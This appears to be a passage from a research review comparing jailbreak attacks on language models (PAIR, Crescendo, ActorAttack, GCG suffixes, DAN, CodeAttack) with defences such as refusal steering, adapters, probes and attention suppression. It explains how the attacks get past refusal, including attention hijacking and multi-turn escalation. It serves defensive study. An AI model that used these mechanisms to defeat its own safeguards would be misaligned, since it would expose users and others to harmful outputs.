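O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of steering in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They looked for features that were active while Phi-3 Mini refused a request, and chose the one that most increased refusals when they held it at a high value. They then ran PAIR and Crescendo on the same five topics, with 90 to 110 Crescendo conversations per topic.

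| Value of the refusal feature | PAIR success | Crescendo success | MMLU score | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not steered | 91.4% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 41.1% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 40.6% |
| 12 | 10.0% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 68.4% |

At the stronger setting, the log-odds of success fell by 4.6 for PAIR and 1.0 for Crescendo. PAIR fell further on every topic, so differences between topics don't explain the contrast. On the petrol-bomb topic, where both attacks started with high success rates, PAIR's rate dropped from 97% to 6% and Crescendo's only from 88% to 45%.

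The stronger setting also cut the model's score on school mathematics from 82.5% to 35.6%. O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the model refusing a benchmark question, so lost ability may account for some of its resistance to both attacks. Lost ability does not explain Crescendo's smaller decline well, because following a long conversation should require at least as much ability as answering one message.

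The Crescendo figures are also unstable. O'Brien and colleagues report that Crescendo's average success rate against the unsteered model with a safety instruction is 29.4% in one table and 71.2% for what appears to be the same condition in another. They attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of using a language model as a judge. The gap is larger than the 23-point effect of steering, so the exact size of that effect is doubtful.

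A larger comparison followed in September 2026. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, tested several edits to Qwen3.5 4B. One steered it along the usual refusal direction. Another added a small LoRA adapter trained on stories and advice that illustrate the constitution of Claude, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants its model to have. A third subtracted a control adapter, trained on similar texts about careful work with no ethical content:

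W' = W + α(B₁A₁ − B₂A₂)

Here B₁A₁ is the constitution adapter's change to the weights W, B₂A₂ is the control adapter's change, and α sets the strength. None of the training texts contained harmful requests or jailbreaks.

Each attack was run from scratch against each edited model. ActorAttack is a multi-turn attack that works toward a request by asking about related people or things. Best-of-75 sends up to 75 randomly garbled copies of a request and succeeds if any one of them works. The adapter figures below are averages over three training runs, calculated from the reported changes.

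| Edit | Best-of-75 | PAIR | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 44.3% | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| Refusal steering | 24.3% | 3.7% | 90.9% | 88.1% |
| Constitution adapter | 26.3% | 19.0% | 88.6% | 77.0% |
| Constitution minus control | 13.0% | 3.1% | 75.3% | 58.8% |

Refusal steering cut PAIR's success rate by 41 percentage points and Crescendo's by only 8, but most of that difference comes from Crescendo's starting rate. In log-odds, PAIR's success fell by 3.0 and Crescendo's by 2.5. ActorAttack's fell by only 0.9, so no single log-odds shift fits all three attacks.

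Comparing two edits avoids the problem of different starting rates. Refusal steering and the subtracted adapter were almost equally effective against PAIR, but ActorAttack succeeded 88.1% of the time against steering and 58.8% against the adapter. If both edits only moved a shared threshold, they should have performed similarly against ActorAttack too. Steering may transfer poorly to conversations because the refusal direction comes from single prompts. At every strength tested, the adapter also gave better multi-turn protection than steering for the same level of compliance with harmless requests.

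Refusal steering and the subtracted adapters also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 points, and the adapters lowered scores on coding and tool use. Results were broadly similar on three other model families, but the effects were smaller and less consistent.

### More turns or more tries

A multi-turn attack usually gets many chances. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n tries succeed at least once with probability

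P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Bullwinkel and colleagues allowed Crescendo up to ten turns and ten backtracks, or about 20 messages. They contrast its 54.2% success rate against circuit breakers with the 3.8% average that the defence's developers reported for single-turn attacks. Repeated tries alone could produce a gap this large, since 20 independent tries with a 3.8% chance each would succeed about 54% of the time. The close match with Crescendo's rate is a coincidence, because many single-turn attacks also involve repeated tries and most Crescendo messages don't ask for the harmful answer.

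Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured the effect of repeated tries more directly. They ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first with up to 50 messages and then with at most ten messages, limited retries and no fresh starts. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule requiring three judges to agree. These are the success rates on Llama 3 8B.

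| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 61.0% | 57.9% | 52.8% | 45.9% |
| XTeaming | 76.6% | 45.3% | 59.5% | 39.0% |
| Chain of Attack | 83.7% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 34.6% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 93.1% | 88.7% | 25.2% | 22.6% |
| ActorBreaker | 52.2% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 18.9% |

Crescendo rose from fourth place to first when every attack had the same budget and judge. Without extra tries, ActorBreaker and XTeaming succeeded much less often, while Crescendo succeeded only slightly less often. Foot-in-the-Door hardly needed the extra tries, but most of its apparent successes did not count under the stricter judging rule.

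Zhang and colleagues then swapped parts between attacks and found that the method of writing prompts mattered most. The two strongest attacks, Crescendo and XTeaming, both write each message in response to the conversation so far. Repeating Crescendo's single strategy with some randomness eventually worked about as well as XTeaming's many planned strategies. But the benchmark has no single-turn attack with the same budget, so its results can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the remaining ten messages.

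Lowet and Kurzeja come closer to such a comparison. On the unedited Qwen model, with the same requests, attacker and judge, PAIR succeeded 44.3% of the time with 15 queries and Crescendo 99.2% with 20. If PAIR's queries were independent tries, five more would raise its success rate to at most about 54%. The extra queries therefore can't fully explain Crescendo's advantage, at least on this model.

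The conversation history and adaptive retries both seem to contribute to the success of Li, Zhang and colleagues' attack on Llama 3 8B. The full attack succeeded on about 94% of requests. Removing only the history lowered this by 25.5 points, so repeated single messages still succeeded on more than two thirds of requests. Removing only the adaptive retries lowered it by 19.7 points, but this also left refusals in the conversation, which made later refusals more likely, so the two effects overlap. In a separate test with the final question held fixed, shuffling or shortening the earlier turns reduced compliance.

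*MultiBreak* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn prompts for the same harmful aims, allowing one try at each. Six-turn conversations had an advantage of up to 44.8% in the categories where single prompts succeeded least often. That figure probably overstates the general effect, because it comes from the categories with the most room for improvement and the paper groups conversations by the number of turns a successful jailbreak had required.

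The number of retries also affects an edited model's measured resistance. *MASCing* (2026), which studies steering in models that route each token through a few specialised subnetworks, runs Crescendo five times per objective and counts the defence as failed if any trial succeeds. Under that rule, a 20% chance of success per trial becomes a 67% chance per objective if trials are independent. Steered and unsteered models both get five trials, which keeps the comparison fair, but the rule can still enlarge or shrink the measured effect of steering.

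### Benign fine-tuning, quantization and pruning

Lowet and Kurzeja's control adapter provides a rare test of harmless fine-tuning under both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. On its own, the adapter raised the success rate of PAIR, a single-turn attack, from 44.3% to about 99%. The success rates of the two multi-turn attacks fell. Crescendo's had little room to rise and went from 99.2% to about 98%, while ActorAttack's went from 95.0% to about 89%.

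If both attacks faced the same threshold, a shift large enough to produce PAIR's rise should have pushed ActorAttack's success rate above 99%. ActorAttack's rate might have fallen because the model became less able to give good answers. The judge counted only specific and convincing answers, and a model that no longer refuses can still give vague ones. Success rates for single-message attacks also moved in opposite directions, rising from 23.6% to about 46% for prompts made with ReNeLLM but falling from 35.2% to about 14% for requests rewritten in the past tense. The different result for ActorAttack is therefore weak evidence that conversations have a special mechanism.

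There seems to be no study designed to compare multi-turn with single-turn attacks on quantized or pruned models using the same requests. Wang and colleagues tested small models against eleven attacks, including the multi-turn attack Crescendo, but quantization had its clearest effect on gradient-optimized attacks.

Single-turn tests can't fill this gap. Suppose quantization lowers the log-odds of success by 0.4 per try, about the shift Kaya found for Llama 3.2 3B. A 5% chance would fall to 3.4%, which a single-try test could easily miss. Over 20 independent tries, the same shift would lower the chance of at least one success from 64% to 50%. But in a real conversation the tries are not independent, because later questions build on earlier answers.

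## What each kind of attack changes inside the model

Attack success rates measure how often a model complies, but not what happens inside it. Some researchers therefore record a model's activations while it reads jailbreak prompts and compare them across attacks. If different kinds of attack bypass refusal through different mechanisms, their activations should differ. Different activations don't prove different mechanisms, though, because the attacks could still depend on the same refusal threshold in the end.

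### Probes and projections

A linear probe is the simplest kind of classifier for activations. For an activation x, it computes

p(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b to match known labels, such as whether each jailbreak worked. A projection measures how far an activation h lies along a direction v that the researcher has already chosen, often as a cosine:

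cos(h, v) = h·v / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

*NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a visual tool for diagnosing jailbreaks. The paper notes that a model may represent similar concepts along different directions in different layers, which makes raw activations hard to compare across layers. Probe outputs are easier to compare because they are on the same scale.

Both methods are only observational. A probe that detects harmful requests shows that the activations contain information about harmfulness, but that information may not affect whether the model refuses.

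### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) compares several kinds of attack on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by measuring a harmfulness direction separately from the refusal direction. Both directions are computed from average activations on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The harmfulness direction comes from the last token of the request, and the refusal direction from the chat-format token that follows it, just before the reply.

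They then projected successful jailbreaks onto these directions. The jailbreaks were made with PAIR, CodeAttack and DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a role-play template. The table describes the signals in layer 27 of Llama's 32.

| Prompt | Harmfulness, end of request | Refusal, just before reply | Both signals during reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | high | high | high |
| DAN | high | low | high |
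| PAIR | below zero | active | high |
| CodeAttack | close to harmless prompts | close to harmless prompts | moderate |
| Harmless request | low | low | low |

On this evidence, the template lowers the model's refusal signal but not its harm signal. PAIR's rewriting makes the request look harmless to the model, and CodeAttack lowers both signals.

Under PAIR, the model complied even though the refusal signal was active. This doesn't fit Chua and colleagues' summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. Either the remaining signal was too weak to cause a refusal, or the projection onto that direction misses part of what makes the model refuse.

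The contrast is also less clear in Qwen, where DAN and PAIR both left moderate to high levels of both signals, with DAN closer to plain harmful requests. Only CodeAttack looked much the same in both models before the reply began. The choice of layer also matters, because in Llama the two directions are most alike around layer 12 and separate in the later layers. However, Chua and colleagues report that each attack's pattern holds across a wide band of layers.

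They computed new directions for the reply from activations averaged over its first 32 tokens. They conclude that the model detects harmful content while writing it, even when it didn't detect the harm in the prompt. But they plotted each group of replies at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the signals look stronger than they are on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues found nearly the opposite for conversations that escalate gradually, where a probe classified most of a harmful reply as harmless.

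The study leaves out GCG because earlier work had already analysed it. According to Chua and colleagues, that work found that successful suffixes capture the model's attention and suppress the refusal direction. That would make GCG's effect inside the model more like DAN's than PAIR's, so the DAN template may have more in common with a gradient-optimized attack than with PAIR, even though DAN and PAIR are both written in ordinary prose.

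### Training that ties the two signals together

Chua and colleagues used these findings to design a fine-tuning method, HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling). It trains the model to activate both directions on harmful prompts and neither on harmless ones. If p_harm and p_ref are the cosines with the two directions, the training minimises

loss on harmful prompts = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

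loss on harmless prompts = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

The method applies similar losses to the activations during the reply. It also includes ordinary training on refusals and a penalty for changing the model's predictions on harmless text.

The next table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The figures are average harmfulness scores from a judge, rescaled from 0 to 1, though Chua and colleagues call them attack success rates. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the attacks succeeded fully or that all succeeded partly. DeepInception is a template that places the request inside nested fictional scenes.

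| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Ordinary fine-tuning | HARC | Qwen2.5 7B, original | Ordinary fine-tuning | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.470 | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.157 | 0.140 |
| PAP | 0.655 | 0.037 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.275 | 0.040 |
| DeepInception | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| CodeAttack | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.505 | 0.340 |

HARC nearly eliminated PAP and DeepInception and greatly weakened PAIR, but CodeAttack's score fell by less than 0.1 in both models. With 100 prompts per attack, a fall that small could be chance. Chua and colleagues give no scores for DAN, the template with the clearest trace, after training, so it is unclear how much HARC helps against it.

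They think CodeAttack resists the training because its prompts barely activate either direction, which leaves almost no signal to strengthen. But the training prompts apparently included none of these attacks, so the method had to generalise from other harmful requests, and CodeAttack's format may be the least like those requests. HARC's effect on CodeAttack also depends on the model. It cut the attack's score from 0.688 to 0.242 on Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 0.632 to 0.438 on Qwen2.5 72B.

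Ordinary fine-tuning lowered PAIR's score about as much as HARC did, so that drop is weak evidence that tying the signals together matters. The two methods differ more clearly in how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. On Llama, ordinary fine-tuning raised that rate from 10.9% to 23.9%, while HARC lowered it to 3.5%. A general shift toward refusal could not have lowered the rate, so HARC seems to have made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

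The tests used fixed prompts released with each attack, and PAIR did not search for new prompts against the trained models. A new search might have recovered some of PAIR's lost success. The protection is also easy to remove. Later fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples returned Llama to its original behaviour.

### Probes that fail on new attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes to find whatever predicts a jailbreak's success, whereas Chua and colleagues chose their directions in advance. They put each of 300 harmful requests into 35 kinds of jailbreak, added the plain requests for a total of 10,800 prompts, and ran them on five models. The probes used only the model's activations at the final token of the prompt, before it had written anything.

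The table shows the accuracy of the linear probes on two tests. The first test used new prompts from the attacks in the training data, and the second used prompts from an attack left out of that data. Half the prompts in the first test were successful jailbreaks, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Familiar attacks | New attack, average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 77% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 62% |
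| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81% | 41% |

Two kinds of nonlinear probe did no better overall, averaging between 48% and 76% on new attacks. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, but acknowledge that their probes might have missed a universal feature.

The drop has at least two other possible causes. One is that a probe can do well on familiar attacks by recognising the attack. Success rates varied widely between attacks, from almost zero to over 90% on Ministral, so a probe that learned which templates usually work would often be right. That would not help it with a new template, even if all the templates weakened refusal in the same way.

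The other is that the probe's cutoff may be wrong for the new attack. The test sets for new attacks seem to include all 300 requests, so they no longer contain equal numbers of successes and failures. This imbalance alone can't explain the worst results. On familiar attacks, the Qwen probe correctly labelled 85% of the successful prompts and 76% of the failed ones, and if those rates had held, its accuracy would have stayed between 76% and 85% for any mixture. But suppose a new template works on 20% of requests and its unusual wording leads the probe to predict success for 80% of them, regardless of the outcome. The accuracy would then be

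0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%

The probe might rank the 300 requests correctly from least to most likely to succeed and still put nearly all of them on the wrong side of its cutoff. An accuracy below 50% therefore doesn't mean that the new attack works in the opposite way. Measuring how well the probe ranks requests within each new attack would distinguish a misplaced cutoff from a real difference in features.

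Ministral had the smallest drop and also the most even mix of successful and failed jailbreaks. Jailbreaks succeeded on it 36% of the time overall, compared with 5% to 12% on the other four models. This fits the idea that unbalanced test sets caused part of the problem.

The dataset uses the same GCG prompts for every model, so the results are weak evidence about suffixes fitted to the model being tested.

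### How early each attack starts to work

Chen and colleagues compared a fitted GCG attack with AutoDAN, TAP, ReNeLLM and GPTFuzzer, which automatically varies jailbreak templates. They collected 100 successful jailbreaks for each attack on each of five models, along with the plain requests that the models had refused. They moved in small steps from the embeddings of each plain request to those of its jailbreak and recorded where the model first stopped refusing.

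For the other four attacks, models often stopped refusing in the first half of the path, and in many cases near the beginning. For GCG, the points where they stopped refusing were more scattered. Chen and colleagues suggest that GCG's garbled suffix depends more on being complete than readable text does. The two Qwen3 models often stopped refusing within the first 5% of the path, while the Llama and Gemma models typically did so between 20% and 60%.

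These early points call for caution because the blended embeddings don't correspond to any real text. The judge counted any reply other than a refusal as a successful jailbreak, which could include confused or irrelevant replies to a meaningless blend.

GCG's scatter could make more of its successes easy to undo by editing the model, even if all five attacks share one threshold. If the push toward compliance grows steadily along the path, attacks that succeed later end closer to the threshold. More of GCG's successes would then end only just past it, where a small increase in refusal would undo them. This might help explain why old suffixes often fail on quantized models. It explains less well why GCG remained weaker on the compressed Vicuna after a new search, since that search could have looked for suffixes that cross the new threshold.

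The other measurements were similar for all five attacks. Nearly all the movement toward answering came from changes to the input that did not affect the harmfulness measure, and Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of a common weakness. But their method almost guarantees that result for three of the attacks. In their tests, GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer keep the original request and add text around it, so the path changes only the added tokens. The harmfulness measure covers only the tokens of the original request, so the changed tokens and the measured tokens can't overlap, whatever mechanism the attack uses.

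### Concepts that shift under GCG

A study from October 2026 looks at GCG in more detail. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories about each side, and the direction is the difference between the average activations. The researchers then fitted GCG suffixes to 620 harmful requests on each of three models and measured the change at the last token before the reply:

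shift = cos(average h without suffix, v) − cos(average h with suffix, v)

A positive shift means that the suffix moved the model's state toward the undesirable side of the pair.

They listed the ten largest shifts for each model on each of two sets of requests. Resistance to hypothetical framing, meaning refusal of a harmful request presented as a "what if", ranks second in both lists for Qwen3 8B and fifth and tenth in those for Gemma 2 9B. It is absent from both lists for Llama 3.1 8B, where the largest shifts are toward gaming a preference model (winning approval without deserving it) and pursuing a proxy for the real goal.

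A GCG suffix moves the same feature as a template that uses a hypothetical scenario, even though the suffix contains no such scenario. The lists also include resistance to encoded requests and, in Gemma, to gradual escalation over a conversation, although the suffix uses neither technique. One explanation is that all these directions share an element of refusal, which GCG lowers. That would support the idea of a shared threshold.

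However, Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a large projection can come from a nearby or correlated direction, so the feature names should not be taken too literally. In Qwen, for example, the directions for warmth and empathy have a cosine similarity of 0.94. Llama's lists include a shift from inclusive to exclusive design, which has no obvious connection with jailbreaks.

The size of the shifts also doesn't closely match how often the attacks succeed. The averages include failed attacks, and on the larger set of requests the suffixes worked 38% of the time on Llama but only 10% on Gemma. Yet the largest shift was about 0.15 in both models. Cosines in different models are not strictly comparable, but the similarity suggests that some of the shift comes from the presence of garbled text. The study didn't test random suffixes, which would show how much, or any other kind of attack.

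Scherbakov and colleagues also tried reversing the shifts. Steering back along the five directions that moved most reduced the average harmfulness score from 0.53 to 0.08 in Qwen, while random directions reduced it to 0.38. In Llama, the score fell from 0.34 to 0.20, and random directions barely changed it. In Gemma, neither kind of steering had much effect. These directions seem to influence whether GCG succeeds, at least in Qwen and Llama.

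### What a weaker refusal signal would do

Attacks can produce different activations simply because their text is different. The last token of a CodeAttack prompt may be part of a program, while the last token of a plain request is usually a word or a full stop, and the activations at that position will partly reflect this. Putting harmless requests into the same code format would show how much of the difference comes from the format. Comparing successful and failed attempts with the same template would show which part of the difference is associated with success. Chua and colleagues' comparison of attacks covers only successful jailbreaks, so it cannot show this.

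Even if the traces are accurate, they don't determine how each attack would respond to an edit. Let H be the harmfulness signal, R the refusal signal and m the refusal margin. The model might add the two signals:

m = aH + bR + c

where a and b are positive constants. An edit that subtracts a fixed amount d from R then lowers the margin by bd on every prompt. All attacks gain equally in log-odds, however different their traces are. An edit that erases the refusal direction, and so sets R to zero, lowers the margin by bR instead. It helps most where the refusal signal was still high.

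Alternatively, refusal might require both signals together:

m = kHR + c

where k is another positive constant. Subtracting d from R now lowers the margin by kHd, so the edit helps only where the harmfulness signal is high. The table applies these rules to the traces in Llama.

| Prompt | Signals add, edit subtracts d | Signals add, edit erases R | Signals multiply, edit subtracts d |
|---|---|---|---|
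| Plain harmful request | same gain as the others | large gain | large gain |
| DAN | same gain as the others | small gain | large gain |
| PAIR | same gain as the others | gain | no gain, or a loss |
| CodeAttack | same gain as the others | almost no gain | almost no gain |

One can therefore use the same traces to predict no interaction between DAN and PAIR, or a large one in either direction. GCG should respond like DAN if its suffixes lower refusal and leave the harmfulness signal intact, but Chua and colleagues did not measure this.

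The probe results are just as ambiguous. They could mean that each attack's success depends on different features, in which case a weaker refusal signal should help some attacks more than others. But the probes may instead have failed because of a misplaced cutoff, and then a weaker signal could help all the attacks equally.

When Lowet and Kurzeja steered a Qwen model toward refusal, PAIR's success rate fell sharply. This would be evidence against the signals multiplying if PAIR affected them in Qwen as it did in Llama. But in the Qwen model that Chua and colleagues examined, PAIR left the harmfulness signal fairly high, so either rule could produce the fall. A better test would be to run DAN, PAIR, CodeAttack and GCG on two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with the refusal direction subtracted and one with it erased.

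## Interventions that test the causes

Researchers can test what makes a jailbreak succeed by changing one component of the model and checking which attacks stop working. If every attack relied on the same mechanism, a change that blocked one should block the rest.

### Blocking one jailbreak with another's vector

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, ran a broad test of this kind on four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They began with 25 kinds of jailbreak, most of them handwritten templates. For each effective kind j, and for a translation into Italian that rarely worked, they built a vector from harmful requests with and without the jailbreak:

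vⱼ = mean of h with jailbreak j − mean of h without it

They scaled the vectors to the same length and subtracted each one while the model processed jailbreak prompts that had previously succeeded. They used 20 prompts of each effective kind. The table shows the share of prompts that still worked, averaged over all kinds.

| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
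| GCG suffixes | 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Refusal suppression | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Prefix injection | 2.7% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| AIM template | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Request hidden among harmless tasks | 1.9% | 13.9% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Request for an encyclopedia article | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Italian translation | 36.2% | 15.4% | 4.2% | not tested |
| Random direction | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

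The GCG vector blocked every template, and no template's vector left more than 3 of the 20 GCG prompts working. Some template vectors were less effective against other templates. On Vicuna 13B, the encyclopedia vector left 7 of 20 AIM prompts working, and on MPT 7B a closely related vector left 11 of 20 prompts of another kind working.

Ball and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks share a component. They also point to the cosine similarities between the vectors, which mostly lie between 0.4 and 0.6. But all the vectors subtract the same baseline, the average activation b for plain harmful requests, and that alone can make them similar. If the averages x₁ and x₂ for two jailbreaks are unrelated to each other and to b, and all three vary by the same amount, then

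cos(x₁ − b, x₂ − b) ≈ ½

The shared baseline also makes the blocking results harder to interpret. Subtracting any of these vectors adds b back, which moves the model toward the state in which it refuses plain harmful requests. That could stop an attack regardless of how the attack bypassed refusal.

The Italian translation partly supports this objection. It succeeded on less than 1% of requests to Qwen, yet subtracting its vector blocked about 96% of the jailbreak prompts that had worked on that model. On Vicuna 13B, however, the subtraction left 36% of such prompts working, far more than with any vector from an effective jailbreak, so something specific to successful jailbreaks probably contributes too. Ball and colleagues tried the subtraction only on jailbreak prompts, so their results don't show how often it would make the models refuse harmless requests.

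The random direction allows a rare comparison of templates and GCG under the same meaningless edit. On the three models with GCG prompts, 65%, 60% and 70% of those prompts still worked after the edit, compared with 66%, 56% and 60% of the other jailbreaks. These results give no sign that GCG suffixes are unusually fragile because the search fitted them to the original model. With only 20 GCG prompts per model, though, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

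### Steering with probes and imitating a vector with text

Kirch and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion because their probes often failed on new kinds of attack. They also used the probes to steer, shifting a model's activations until the probe predicted that a jailbreak would succeed or fail. Shifts toward success nearly doubled the attack success rate, while shifts toward failure protected the models about as well as safety fine-tuning did. Nonlinear probes had larger and more reliable effects than linear ones.

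The steering test used 100 plain harmful requests, so it shows that the features influence compliance but not which attacks depend on them. Features learned from jailbreaks evidently also affect compliance without one, which fits a shared refusal margin better than a separate set of features for each attack.

In a bachelor's thesis, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) tested whether text added to a prompt can have the same effect as a steering vector. The imitation was almost perfect for a vector that makes the model answer in German, but results were mixed for a vector against refusal. On Gemma 2 2B, the added text stopped the model from using refusal phrases on 91% of 22 harmful requests, but the model gave harmful answers to only 27%, compared with 50% when the vector itself was used. Akar notes that a suffix can closely match the vector's activations and still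 fail as a jailbreak, which is a reason for caution about inferring a common mechanism from similar activations.

### How GCG suffixes capture attention

Stopping two attacks with the same vector doesn't show how either one gets past refusal. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied how GCG does so, mainly in Gemma 2 2B with about 1,200 suffixes. When they prevented the few formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply from attending to the suffix, nearly all of 1,000 previously successful attacks failed. Blocking the suffix's influence on the tokens after these stopped attacks only occasionally.

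They also ran the test in reverse, taking the attention output at the formatting tokens from a successful attack and inserting it into a failed attempt at the same request. Most of the failed attempts then succeeded. The effect of a GCG suffix therefore seems to pass mainly through a few tokens just before the reply.

A suffix does more there than make the model start by agreeing. Even when Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied an opening that agreed to the request, blocking the path stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. This may be why the augmented refusal training that Xie and colleagues tested on Llama 3 protected the model against forced openings but not against GCG suffixes.

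To measure how strongly a suffix dominates, they calculated its share of the attention output at the last token before the reply:

D = (Yₛ · Y) / ‖Y‖²

Here Y is the whole attention output at that token in one layer, and Yₛ is the part that comes from the suffix. The shares of all the tokens in the prompt add to 1. In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other added text, including handwritten instructions to begin by agreeing. The harmful request's contribution shrank sharply. Ma and colleagues' proposed explanation of cache eviction relies on a similar shift of attention away from the harmful words.

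Ben-Tov and colleagues then weakened this effect without retraining the models. They divided the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's text to the formatting tokens by ten. They measured ordinary usefulness with MMLU and AlpacaEval, which tests how well models respond to open-ended instructions.

| Model | GCG success, before → after | MMLU, before → after | AlpacaEval, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
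| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 56.7% → 55.7% | 65.6% → 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 57.5% → 56.9% | 35.2% → 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% |

The models kept almost all of their measured ability, so a loss of ability probably doesn't explain why GCG succeeded less often. But the researchers used existing suffixes, and a new search against the altered model might find suffixes that work in another way.

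The suppression was tested only on GCG, so it is unknown whether templates, PAIR or Crescendo depend on the same path. Ben-Tov and colleagues say handwritten jailbreaks also hijack attention strongly, though less than GCG does, so the difference between GCG and templates could be one of degree. If suppression stopped GCG but had no effect on equally successful templates, that would be good evidence that the two depend on separate paths.

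### Attention heads that attacks suppress

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, each of which computes its own weights for the earlier tokens. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, measured how much individual heads contribute to the refusal direction. They used several attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of compliance. Of about 10,000 attempts, they kept only those in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the attack, which left 176 for Llama 3 8B and 378 for Llama 2 7B.

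One group of attention heads, mostly in early layers, contributed strongly to refusal of plain harmful requests but much less under attack. Another group, mostly in middle layers, contributed even more under attack.

To test the first group, Yin and colleagues pushed the output of those heads away from refusal while the models read plain harmful requests. Compliance rose from about zero to 99.5% in Llama 3 and 83.7% in Llama 2. The same push on randomly chosen heads produced compliance of only 4.0% and 10.2%. Pushing a small number of heads was enough to produce most of the effect.

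Yin and colleagues stress that this shows one way to stop refusal, and that real attacks may also use others. Erasing the refusal direction also stops refusal, but that doesn't mean every jailbreak erases it. A more direct test would restore these heads' normal output during an attack and check whether the model refuses again. Yin and colleagues also pooled the attacks, so their results don't show whether GCG and PAIR suppress the same heads.

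The second group of heads is harder to interpret. When Yin and colleagues disabled it during attacks, refusal-related activity in the middle layers fell by 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3. They regard these heads as a source of harm signals that survive the attack. But the heads responded mainly to the attack's own text, while the words of the harmful request affected both groups about equally. Some of the surviving signal may therefore reflect the style of a jailbreak more than the harm in the request. Yin and colleagues also chose this group because its activity rose under attack, which partly explains its strong response to the attack's text.

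A detector built from a wider set of components is better evidence that useful information survives. It read Gemma 2B's activations to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. On SALAD-Bench, a test that includes jailbreak prompts, the detector scored 0.98 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The model's own refusals, treated as its classification of each prompt, scored 0.27.

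### Producing the harmful answer

Getting past refusal is only part of a successful jailbreak, because the model must also write the answer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that support this second step. They scored each weight w by how much it helps the model write a known harmful answer:

score(w) = w · ∂L/∂w, where L = −log p(answer | request)

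A strongly negative score means that setting the weight to zero would make the answer less likely. They removed the weights with these scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights.

Weights identified from one type of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech. The next table shows the effect on different attacks, as an average harmfulness score from 0 to 1. The last row shows the effect of later fine-tuning on harmless data, with no jailbreak in the prompt.

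| Attack or later change | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.281 → 0.002 | attack ineffective | attack ineffective |
| AIM template, in ten languages | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Encoded request | model can't decode it | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Many-shot, longest prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

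In Llama, GCG and the AIM template started with similar scores, and pruning reduced both by more than 99%. The two attacks seem to depend on some of the same weights, even if they get past refusal differently. The comparison is weaker because it is unclear whether the researchers searched for a new GCG suffix on the pruned model.

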